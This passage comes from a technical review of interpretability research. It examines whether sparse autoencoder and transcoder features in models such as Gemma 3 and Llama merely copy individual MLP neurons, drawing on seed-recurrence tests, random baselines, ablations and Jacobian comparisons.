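Shabalin and Piotrowski also report figures for one layer two thirds of the way through each model, using a threshold of 0.6. The table below gives these figures for the sparse Gemma 3 transcoders, all of which have 262,144 features. The last column gives the value of r at which the formula holds for the two shares.

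| Model | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Neuron features, share of activations | Implied ratio r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 8 |

The ratio is this high partly because between a quarter and two fifths of the features in each dictionary never fired in the sample, and these are counted among the rest.

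The relevant percentage depends on how a researcher uses the dictionary. About 1 in 17 features in the 1B transcoder is a neuron feature, but neuron features make up more than half of the features active on a particular token. The second figure is usually more relevant to explaining a model's answer to a prompt, because that work typically looks at active features.

The share of the dictionary made up of neuron features rises with model size in the Gemma family, and Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute this to the growing number of neurons. Each layer has 6,912 neurons in the 1B model and 21,504 in the 27B model, while the dictionaries stay the same size. If every neuron had one feature for each sign, these features would fill 5.3% of the dictionary for the 1B model and 16.4% for the 27B model. The late-layer averages in the longer table, 3.6% and 17.7%, fit this explanation well. The 37.1%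 for the 27B layer is too high to fit, because it amounts to about 97,000 neuron features, and one per sign would give only 43,008. Many neurons in that layer must have several features matching the same sign, some of which may only just pass the looser threshold.

### Early layers and other exceptions

Neuron features are generally more common later in a model. In the sparse transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, their share of activations rises from near zero in the earliest layers to over 50% in the middle layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy. They haven't tested this, and they note that the share in early layers also varies with how researchers initialise and train the transcoder.

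Two transcoders go against the trend. From early to late layers, the share of activations falls from 26% to 14% in Qwen 3 1.7B and from 43% to 35% in Gemma 2 2B. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe the Qwen transcoders as weak, with fewer neuron features in general, but they don't explain either decline in detail.

The Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B dictionaries also differ in design because they are cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. A neuron writes only to the output of its own layer, so even a feature that matches it perfectly there may also write to later layers. In the late layers of these two dictionaries, features whose encoder vectors match a neuron still have about half of their squared decoder length in later layers, compared with generally more than 80% for other features. Many of the matching features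 are therefore not complete copies of a neuron.

The Llama 3.1 8B transcoder has an unusually high share of neuron features because it is small, with about 32,000 features for 14,336 neurons, or just over one per signed unit. In late layers, its neuron features account for 34% of activations, which is close to their share of the dictionary, so they don't fire much more often than the other features.

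The share of activations that come from neuron features also depends heavily on the training method. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their own transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. With 64 features active per token and a threshold of 0.7, neuron features accounted for 25% of activations in a dictionary of 32,000 features and 13% in one of a million. In transcoders that learn a separate activation threshold for each feature, the share stayed near 47% at every size they tried.

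### How many neurons have a matching feature

Prevalence measures how much of a dictionary consists of neuron copies, while coverage measures how many of the layer's neurons have at least one match. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured coverage at three thresholds for their transcoders with 64 active features per token.

| Minimum cosine | 32,000 features | 65,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
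| 0.5 | 86.0% | 91.7% | 94.1% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| 0.7 | 78.3% | 86.7% | 89.9% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 86.0% | 84.6% |

At a threshold of 0.7, the share of neurons with a matching feature rises from 78% to 93% as the dictionary grows. With 256,000 features, or 25 per neuron, about 7% of neurons still have no match, and making the dictionary four times larger doesn't lower that figure.

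These figures use only the decoder vectors and count a neuron as covered if a feature matches just one of its signs. The stricter two-sided test gives lower coverage. The dictionary of 256,000 features contains about 14,200 neuron features, which would cover only 69% of the 20,480 signed units even if each matched a different one. The 93% also calls for caution because the simulators in the distillation experiment would have counted as matches despite their poor encoder cosines.

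In Google's sparse transcoder for the same layer, a neuron that matches any feature typically matches two, and the average is 2.5. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe the usual pattern as one feature for each sign, with an occasional extra copy. This supports treating the signs as separate units, since nothing in the transcoder's design favored separating them.

Coverage is much lower in a mixture-of-experts model. One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons across its experts. A typical transcoder has about twice as many features, enough in principle to copy both signs of every neuron. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder on this layer, only 15.8% of its features were neuron features, and these represented only 25.6% of the neurons. Neurons that fired more often were more likely to have a copy.

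A dictionary may capture what a neuron does even if none of its features match that neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained gated MLP layers to imitate layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. A student with the same architecture and number of neurons (10,240) reproduced only 72.6% of the original neurons at a threshold of 0.7. As in the story model, many decoder vectors matched almost perfectly, while the encoder vectors matched less well. A student with 2,560 neurons reproduced 6.3% of the original neurons but left at most 15% of the layer's output unexplained.

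The smaller student seems to have approximated some neurons with combinations of others. One original neuron fires on opening brackets around asides, and no student neuron had a cosine above 0.26 with it. The student's output still moved in that neuron's write direction on the right tokens, mainly because of neurons for dashes, commas and digits. For each original neuron, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how the student's output along the neuron's write direction differed between tokens where the neuron was among the 32 most active and all other tokens. They counted a neuron as represented if the student preserved at least 70% of this difference, measured in standard deviations. By this measure, the student represented about 7% of the original neurons without a matching neuron of its own, compared with 9% that had a match at the lenient threshold they used here.

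### SAEs trained on the MLP output

An SAE trained on the MLP output needs a different version of the test because it never receives the vector that enters the layer. Comparing its encoder vectors with the neurons' input weights would make no sense. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead compared both the encoder and decoder vectors of each feature with the neurons' write directions.

They trained two such SAEs on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, each with 262,144 features and 64 active per token. At a threshold of 0.5 for both the input and output weights, neuron features made up 4.39% of the dictionary and 19.2% of activations. The median neuron feature fired 14 times as often as the median of the other features. Their own transcoder of the same size and sparsity had similar shares, about 5.4% and 19.6%, but at a stricter threshold of 0.7. The SAEs therefore seem to contain fewer close copies of neurons,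 though both the SAEs and the transcoder have a small group of frequently active neuron features.

This version is also weaker evidence that a feature is a copy. Both comparisons use the same vector, and an SAE's encoder and decoder vectors tend to be similar anyway (their median cosine is 0.5 in Nanda's SAE), so a match on one side makes a match on the other more likely. Because the test doesn't use the neuron's input weights, it also can't distinguish between two neurons that write in the same direction but fire on different text.

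For an SAE trained on MLP activations, the equivalent test would compare both the encoder and decoder vectors with the neuron's axis. Nanda compared only the decoder vectors. He found that 3.9% of features matched a single neuron, which is close to the 4.39% here, but this may be a coincidence because the models, thresholds and kinds of activation all differ.

Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test SAEs on the residual stream, the kind that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. For these SAEs, a researcher could compare a feature's decoder vector with the write directions of all the neurons in earlier layers. Chance matches would not be a serious problem, because even for the 225,280 neurons in the first 22 layers of Gemma 3 4B, Zhang's formula gives a limit of 0.10 for the best match with a random direction. Matching the encoder is harder because other parts of the model also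 add to the stream, so a feature can respond to a neuron's write direction even when that neuron is inactive.

It is also unclear whether a transcoder could work without neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski believe that features need a cosine of at least 0.4 with some neuron, but they did not test this rigorously. Their main results come from base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and mostly English text, and they do not explain in general why some training methods produce so many more neuron features than others. One clue is that starting the encoder vectors at the neurons' own directions produces far more matches. Also, most of the features that reappear across seeds in their fixed-sparsity transcoders are neuron features.

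## Retraining and random baselines

A random combination of all 512 neurons in the one-layer model would pass every test described so far. No neuron would share its top examples or correlate strongly with it, and no single neuron would dominate its weights. But there would be no reason to think that the model uses this combination, so showing that a feature isn't a neuron doesn't show that the model uses its direction.

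An SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations sparsely and accurately, so its training doesn't show whether the network uses a feature. Bricken and colleagues pointed out that a feature could in theory capture a pattern in the training text that has no role in the network's predictions. Researchers can check for this by retraining with a different seed to see whether the feature reappears, or by replacing trained weights with random ones to see which results still hold. Both checks are indirect, whereas changing the feature's activation and measuring the effect on the output gives direct evidence.

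### Retraining the whole model

Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on each of their two one-layer transformers, which differed only in their seeds. For each feature in the first SAE, they looked for the feature in the second whose activations correlated most with its own over about 40 million tokens. They couldn't compare weights, because neuron 5 in one transformer doesn't correspond to neuron 5 in the other.

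The Arabic script feature had a counterpart in another model with a correlation of 0.91. The correlations were 0.92 for the DNA and Hebrew features and 0.85 for the base64 feature. The Hebrew feature is therefore much more similar to a feature from another model than to any neuron in its own, where the highest correlation was 0.10.

These four features were easy to analyze and may not be typical. Across the dictionary, the median correlation between a feature and its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way between the two transformers. The comparison favors the features somewhat, because each feature had 4,096 candidate matches and each neuron had only 512.

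Features match across transformers better than neurons do, which is also evidence that most features are not copies of neurons. If they were, they should match about as poorly as the neurons do. This is weaker evidence about any single feature, because a few neurons do recur across models, and a copy of one of those would also have a good counterpart.

Agreement between the two models could still come from the text, since both learned from the same dataset. To test this, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in the first transformer, which kept the same numbers but destroyed whatever structure training had given them. An SAE trained on the shuffled model found many features for single tokens, such as "span" and "nature". Other features fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as code, and the researchers couldn't make sense of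 them. They concluded that the trained model's activations have a richer structure than the text alone would produce.

This control is stronger evidence for the dictionary as a whole than for any single feature. A feature that responds to a single token remains doubtful, because the shuffled model also had such features. The judgment also relied on people reading examples. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Heap and colleagues, who found features even in transformers with random weights.

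### Retraining only the dictionary

Most later studies keep the model fixed and retrain only the SAE or transcoder, which lets researchers compare the weights directly. The neurons are then the same in every run, so a feature that copies one has a good chance of reappearing. Recurrence is evidence that a feature isn't an accident of one training run, but not that it differs from a neuron.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two SAEs to maximize their average cosine similarity, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features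 trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Some of the features without a partner were easy to interpret, so a clear meaning doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear. For example, one fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict quite accurately where it would fire.

Shabalin and Piotrowski used the same threshold of 0.7 for both vectors to compare pairs of transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. These were TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of features (here 64) active on each token. The researchers also counted how many of the recurring features were neuron features, whose vectors both closely match those of one neuron. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

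| Dictionary size | Recurring features | Recurring neuron features | Share of neuron features that recur | Share of other features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 94% | 9% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 94% | 6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 94% | 5% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 91% | 1% |

Neuron features make up 78% of the recurring features in the smallest dictionary but just under half in the largest. They fire more often than the rest, so they still account for 71% to 79% of recurring-feature activations at every dictionary size.

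Shabalin and Piotrowski note that the 22,000 recurring features in the largest dictionary are not many more than the layer's 20,480 signed neurons. But 11,500 of those features don't match a neuron by the researchers' own rule, so the two numbers measure different things. The smallest dictionary has only 2,200 recurring features without a match. Some of the unmatched features may fall just below the rule's cosine threshold of 0.7.

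SAEs trained on the MLP output gave a similar result, though with a looser threshold of 0.5 for counting a feature as a neuron feature. With 262,144 features in each SAE, 83.4% of the neuron features recurred, compared with only 1.2% of the others. The other features are so numerous that this 1.2% is about 3,000 features, or roughly a quarter of all those that recurred.

### The exception: learned thresholds

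The pattern reverses in JumpReLU transcoders, which learn a separate activation threshold for each feature. In a transcoder with 262,144 features, Shabalin and Piotrowski found about 67,000 recurring features and 13,000 neuron features. The overlap they report implies that nearly all the neuron features recurred, so about 54,000 recurring features don't match a neuron.

They have no explanation for this group and leave it to future work, but its existence means that their general statement that only neuron features recur across seeds doesn't hold for JumpReLU. This matters in practice because 12 of the 13 open transcoders in which they measured the share of neuron features use learned thresholds. In those transcoders, we can't assume that a feature is unstable just because it isn't a neuron.

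The activation function is not the only cause. The JumpReLU transcoders also came from a different codebase. A TopK transcoder of the same size from that codebase had 28,000 recurring features, compared with about 21,000 in the main experiments. Both had about 14,000 neuron features.

### Why the 2023 and 2026 results differ

In the 2023 study, more than half of the features had a counterpart with a correlation above 0.7. Only about 20% recurred in the TopK transcoder with 65,000 features, even though it has a similar number of features per neuron to the 2023 dictionary. The 2023 study also retrained the transformer, but that can't explain its higher rate because it should have made matching harder.

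One difference is whether features are matched by their activations or by their weights. Two features can fire on the same tokens but have quite different weights, as happened in the student network trained on children's stories. Such a pair would match by activations but not by weights.

The dictionaries also differ in type. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, like those of 2023, agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs do, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 reported that more than 90% of features were shared.

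Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap in larger dictionaries and more after longer training. The 2023 SAE had 4,096 features and was trained on 8 billion activation vectors, whereas the TopK transcoders had at least eight times as many features and were trained on about 490 million tokens.

The number of active features per token can have an even larger effect. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable across seeds after a billion training tokens when 64 were active per token. The figure fell to about 56% with 128 active features and to nearly zero with 256. In the same study, six statistics from a single run predicted which features would be stable, with an AUC of 0.869. A researcher who can't retrain could use such a prediction as a rough substitute.

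Finally, the studies used different models and different kinds of activation. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time between the 2023 and 2026 setups, so we can't say how much each contributes.

### What features keep from their random start

Comparing weights has another problem in TopK transcoders, because many features never move far from their random starting vectors. The encoder vectors of features that didn't match a neuron had a median cosine of 0.48 with their starting values. Two random directions in this 2,560-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

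Such leftovers can make a feature fail the seed comparison even if both runs learned the same thing. Suppose a feature in each run has a cosine of c with its own starting vector, and the rest of its encoder vector is identical in the two runs. The two starting vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other, so they contribute almost nothing to the similarity. The cosine between the two features is then about

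1 − c²

For c = 0.48 this is 0.77, which just passes the threshold of 0.7. For any c above 0.55 it is below 0.7, so the pair fails. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that these features' cosines were spread almost evenly over the whole range, so a large share must be above 0.55, and those features could hardly have counted as recurring under this rule.

The calculation shows only that if these features had learned the same thing in both runs, the test would have missed it. Comparing activations across the two runs would be a fairer test. The calculation may also help explain the JumpReLU result, since most of the active features in the JumpReLU transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski checked had moved far from their starting vectors. They didn't test this explanation.

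Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the company's open collection for Gemma 2, started from the same seed. Features in two of these SAEs might therefore be similar partly because the SAEs had the same starting point.

Shabalin and Piotrowski directly tested the effect of the starting point in the experiment described earlier. They started the encoder vectors at neurons' input weights and the decoder vectors at zero. After training, 92% of the features had an encoder cosine above 0.5 with some neuron, compared with 11% after a random start.

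Much of that increase probably comes from the starting point, since features that would have stayed near a random direction could now stay near a neuron. The decoder vectors are more informative because they had to be learned from scratch, and most of them also ended up pointing roughly along a neuron's write direction. But this is unsurprising, because if a feature fires whenever a certain neuron is active, the output it has to predict will contain that neuron's write direction.

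The stricter test, which requires both vectors to match the same neuron, gives a smaller effect. In transcoders with 32 active features per token, the share of neuron features rose from 8% to 30%. The share rose at every dictionary size and sparsity level the researchers tried, in both Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B.

The number of neuron features in a dictionary depends partly on how researchers train it. If one model's transcoder has 5% neuron features and another's has 15%, the difference is evidence about the models only if researchers trained both transcoders the same way. A low count doesn't show that the model itself rarely uses single neurons.

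### Features that fail to recur

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, differing only in their random seeds. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 SAEs. Many features reappeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

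Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio the researchers chose because unstable features fire less often. Descriptions of unstable features also tended to be more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of those for stable features.

The individual directions of the unstable features changed between runs, but as a group they spanned much the same part of the activation space every time, so they weren't simply noise.

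Two SAEs can cover the same three-dimensional subspace with different directions. Suppose one uses (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the other uses (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). The directions within each set are perpendicular, but no direction in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none match at a threshold of 0.7. The model may use this subspace without using either set of directions in particular.

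A feature that copies a neuron is more likely to recur after retraining, because the nonlinear function singles out the neuron axes, whereas nothing may single out one direction within a shared region. If a feature fails to recur, that is evidence against its particular direction, but weaker evidence against the information it carries. Gerasimov and colleagues didn't compare their stable features with neurons, so some of those features may follow the write directions of neurons in earlier layers.

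### Comparing trained features with random ones

Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE performs when much of it stays random. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features each, and compared them with three baselines:

- a frozen decoder, whose vectors keep their random starting values while the encoder learns
- a frozen encoder, whose vectors stay random while the decoder and the activation thresholds learn
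- a soft-frozen decoder, whose vectors can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values

The table gives results for one type of SAE in the middle of the model. Probing measures how accurately the single best feature detects a concept, and guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether swapping feature activations can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language its people speak.

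| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The baselines also did well on interpretability. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and another used it to predict which texts would activate the feature. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 87% for the best baseline.

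Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures aren't enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. That seems right, but their claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. It relies on picking the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across the models and layers they tested, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

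The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A vector of length 1 can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value and still have a cosine of 0.6 with any perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski accepted a cosine of 0.6 as a match with a neuron for some transcoders, so the constraint left these vectors room to learn something. A stricter version required a cosine of at least 0.95 with the starting value, which limited the cosine with any perpendicular direction to 0.31. This version still scored 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing, which supports the main point better than the headline comparison does.

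A feature from a partly random dictionary can differ from every neuron and also have a clear description, so these two common pieces of evidence don't together show that a feature is a discovery. Researchers who use a score as evidence for a set of features should show that those features score better than features from partly random dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues didn't test transcoders, so the size of the gap between trained features and these baselines is unknown for transcoders.

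They also tested SAEs on artificial data, where they knew the correct answer. They generated 100-dimensional vectors by adding together about 20 of 3,200 random directions at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 features and the right level of sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

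TopK did far better when all directions were equally common, recovering 99.9% of them, while the other types recovered almost none. This advantage didn't carry over to the real model, where TopK's frozen versions were again competitive. The artificial directions were also independent of one another, unlike concepts in text, so the percentages don't estimate recovery in language models. The experiment does show that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well with mostly wrong directions, none of which needs to resemble a neuron.

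### Features that combine other features

Even a feature that recurs and combines many neurons may not be a basic unit. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give the example of a blue square in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. A small SAE might have one feature for blue and another for square. A larger one might also have a feature for blue squares, because using one feature is sparser than using two.

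The reason is the same as for neurons that always fire together. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1 and both are present at strength 1, representing them separately incurs a sparsity penalty of 2. A single feature that points halfway between them needs an activation of only 1.41. The SAE can lower its penalty this way even if the model represents color and shape separately.

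Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of the first. The first SAE had 49,152 features for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. The meta-SAE was trained to reconstruct each feature's decoder vector from a dictionary of 2,304 directions, using about four per vector.

It split a feature for Albert Einstein into directions for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 features, a language model given descriptions of the parts picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of smaller SAEs trained directly on the model.

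The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so a large part of a typical feature is missing from its decomposition. The parts aren't necessarily basic units either, since they come from another SAE with the same incentive to combine things. But the experiment shows that a specific, interpretable feature can be largely a sum of more general ones.

Those more general parts could themselves be neurons. Suppose a model had separate neurons for "large", "blue" and "square", and an SAE learned a feature for large blue squares with equal weights on all three. Its cosine similarity with each neuron would be only 0.58, so the usual tests would not identify it as a neuron copy, and it might well recur across seeds. But the feature would add little to what a researcher could learn from the three neurons. To detect this, the researcher would have to interpret the neurons with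 the largest weights one by one and check whether their meanings together account for the feature's.

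## Comparing effects on the model's output

If a feature is a copy of a neuron, the two should shift the model's predictions in the same direction. Comparing their effects also shows whether the model uses the feature. If a feature that fires on Arabic text also makes the model predict Arabic text, that match can't be a direct result of the SAE's training, which doesn't depend on what the model does with the activations.

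### Logit weights

At its last step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. A unit's logit weights are the amounts by which it raises or lowers each token's logit per unit of activation. Bricken and colleagues calculated them for feature i as

logit weights = dᵢ W_out N W_U

Here dᵢ is the feature's decoder vector, W_out holds the MLP layer's output weights, N is a linear approximation of the model's final normalization step, and W_U is the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. For a neuron, the neuron's axis replaces dᵢ. If an Arabic token has a logit weight of 0.5 and the feature's activation is 6, the token's logit rises by 3, which multiplies its odds against a token with a weight of zero by e³, or about 20.

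For the Arabic script feature, most tokens have logit weights near zero. Arabic characters and the partial tokens that help form them make up a small, separate group with much higher weights. Neuron 489, the neuron most correlated with the feature, has no such group, and many of the tokens it promotes most are Russian or Korean. Its weights for Arabic tokens are only slightly above zero on the whole, and some are negative. In a scatter plot of the two sets of weights, only the feature's weights cleanly separate the Arabic tokens from the rest.

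Neuron 470 is a closer match for the base64 feature. It raises the logits of base64 tokens somewhat, but it mainly promotes other tokens, such as file name endings. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the neuron probably helps represent base64 but mostly does other things.

Correlating logit weights over the whole vocabulary can be misleading. The activations of the Arabic feature and its counterpart in the second transformer correlate at 0.91, but the two features' logit weights correlate less, even though both features clearly promote Arabic tokens. Most tokens have weights near zero, which probably reflect interference and differ between the two models. Comparing the tokens that each unit promotes most is more informative.

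Logit weights also partly repeat the decoder test, because a feature's logit weights are the sum of the neurons' logit weights, each multiplied by the matching decoder entry. Combinations of neurons whose effects cancel can make a feature's decoder vector look more spread out than its effect is, and the logit weights leave these combinations out. But logit weights can't distinguish a thresholded copy of a neuron from an exact one, since both have the same decoder vector.

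### Setting a unit to zero

Logit weights may overstate a feature's importance. The weights may be too small to matter at the activations that occur in practice, or the feature may fire only where other features make the promoted tokens very unlikely. The linear approximation of the normalization step may also be poor. In models with several layers, logit weights also leave out whatever later layers do with the feature.

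Ablation avoids these problems by changing the model's activations directly. Bricken and colleagues ran a text through the model up to the MLP layer, subtracted the Arabic feature's contribution at every token, and ran the rest of the model as usual. The model became worse at predicting Arabic characters, more so where the feature had been more active. The only tokens it predicted better were punctuation marks that other scripts also use. The researchers also fixed the feature at its highest observed activation while the model continued a list of numbers, and the resulting text fitted the interpretation of the feature.

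A researcher can test for a copy by ablating the neuron in the same way as the feature and comparing the changes token by token. If the feature is an exact copy, the changes should be the same. If it is a thresholded copy, ablating the neuron should also affect tokens on which the neuron is only weakly active and the feature is inactive. If the model uses neuron 489, ablating it should affect predictions in several languages.

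### The Jacobian test

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder features with the layer they replace by looking at the effects of small changes in the input. The Jacobian of a layer is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. These rates depend on the input, so each token has its own Jacobian.

For a transcoder, the matrix is a sum over the features active on the token:

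J = Σ d_f e_fᵀ

e_f is the encoder vector of feature f, and d_f is its decoder vector. Each term is a rank-one matrix whose (i, j) entry is the i-th entry of d_f times the j-th entry of e_f. The true layer's Jacobian is a similar sum over neurons, with each neuron's write direction in place of d_f and the gradient of its activation in place of e_f.

To compare two Jacobians, the researchers treated each as one long vector and calculated the cosine similarity between them. For two rank-one matrices, this equals the cosine between their output vectors times the cosine between their input vectors. A feature whose input and output vectors each have a cosine of 0.7 with a neuron's therefore has a cosine of about 0.49 with that neuron's part of the Jacobian.

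In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder had a cosine of about 0.3 with the true layer. The neuron features alone did just as well, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. The pattern was similar in the later layers of six transcoders for the 4B, 12B and 27B models. The other features scored around 0.1 there, except in the last few layers, and the researchers could not explain this exception.

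A score of 0.3 is low, but a perfect 1 isn't possible with so few active features. If a layer's Jacobian consisted of 200 equally large, perpendicular parts, a transcoder that copied 50 of them perfectly would score √(50/200), or 0.5. Still, in late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a baseline that kept only the layer's most active neurons, as many as there were active features.

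A feature that combines neurons can also score well on this test, even though the true Jacobian is a sum over neurons. Suppose k neurons are active and contribute equally to the Jacobian, with mutually perpendicular input directions and mutually perpendicular output directions. A perfect copy of one neuron then scores 1/√k, and so does a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors are equal mixtures of all k neurons. The low score of the other features is therefore evidence that most of them don't follow the layer's computation closely, even as combinations of neurons.

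The Jacobian, however, is a first-order measure that describes only tiny changes around inputs the model already receives, and computing it does not intervene on the model. A larger change could switch on features that are inactive on a token and so contribute nothing to its Jacobian. A feature can also predict the output correctly and still score zero. Suppose two input coordinates are always equal in real text, and the layer depends only on the first while the feature depends only on the second. Their outputs agree on every text, but their gradients are perpendicular, so the feature scores zero. It would predict the wrong output if a researcher changed only the first coordinate.

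Attribution graphs give a different result for early layers. These graphs estimate how much each active unit contributed to a particular prediction, including its effects through later units. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neuron features made up 38% to 77% of the units in the last third of the layers, depending on the transcoder and how many units they kept. In the first third of Gemma 3 4B, however, the share fell from 25% to 13% when they kept only the most influential features. Features that don't match a neuron therefore seem to matter more in early layers, at least in a model that uses the transcoder's version of each layer.

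### Addition in Llama 3.1 8B

The most direct evidence comes from a layer whose neurons researchers already understood. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It uses the same 28 neurons in layer 18 for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. Groups of these neurons track the sum with different periods. For example, a neuron with a period of 10 responds similarly to sums of 4, 14 and 24, so it carries information about the last digit.

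Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the corresponding features in three transcoders for that layer. They selected features whose decoder vectors had at least 40% of their length within the 16-dimensional space that carries the sum, compared with about 6% for a random direction. In the transcoder with 131,072 features, 87 met this threshold, and 63 of those had decoder vectors with a cosine above 0.7 with one of the 28 neurons.

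The researchers then removed different groups of units and measured how often the model still added correctly.

| Units removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 closely matched features | 75.2% |
| The other 24 features | No noticeable change |

Removing the 87 features does nearly as much damage as removing the neurons. The activations of the 63 closely matched features also had an average correlation of 0.78 with those of their neurons over all pairs of numbers from 1 to 99. These results are good evidence that the transcoder mostly copied a mechanism already visible in the neurons.

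The study's detailed results don't support the claim in its main text that removing neuron features alone caused the fall in accuracy to 30.6%. Removing the 63 closely matched features lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points, and removing the other 24 as well lowered it by another 45. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the 24 features to be artifacts of incomplete training, because removing them alone had no noticeable effect. But the combined result could instead mean that the model tolerates losing part of the signal for the sum, so that the 24 features matter only once the 63 are gone. Subtracting the 63 features' contributions at double strength reduced accuracy to 43.7%, which fits this explanation.

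The 24 features don't look like copies of neurons. Only ten of them fire on the addition problems, and the researchers could predict the activations of those ten only by using all 28 neurons together.

### Position within a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, that fire at particular character positions within a line. Together, these features help the model predict where a line will break. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for similar features in Gemma 3 4B. They split *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of fixed width and recorded the average activation of each feature and neuron at each character position.

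Of the eight features with the clearest peaks in layer 20, seven had a neuron that peaked at the same position and over a similar range. For one of the seven, only the activation pattern matched, not the weights. That feature had a sharper peak than the neuron and may reach a similar result in a different way.

A matching pattern is weak evidence by itself, because smooth curves over the same hundred positions can easily resemble one another. The eighth feature, for example, had a broad peak, and the patterns of 462 neurons correlated with it at more than 0.7, but none of those neurons had matching encoder weights.

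This case mostly supports copying, but the figure of seven in eight isn't typical of the whole model. Across all 34 layers, a looser filter found 142 features with some peak, but only 27 of them (19%) were neuron features. The comparison also measures when the units fire, not how they affect the output. Ablating neurons in the relevant layers slightly reduced the model's accuracy at predicting line breaks. To show that a feature and its neuron have the same effect, a researcher would have to ablate each separately and compare the changes in the output.

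### The color red

Of the three examples, the earlier one of the Russian word for "red" is the best evidence for a real combination. Three neurons were active in layer 22. Neuron 5039 responds to "red" and "transparent", neuron 7405 to many color words, and neuron 10102 to tokens that sound alike, such as "red" and "ted". Ablation suggested that neurons 5039 and 7405 together help the model predict "red".

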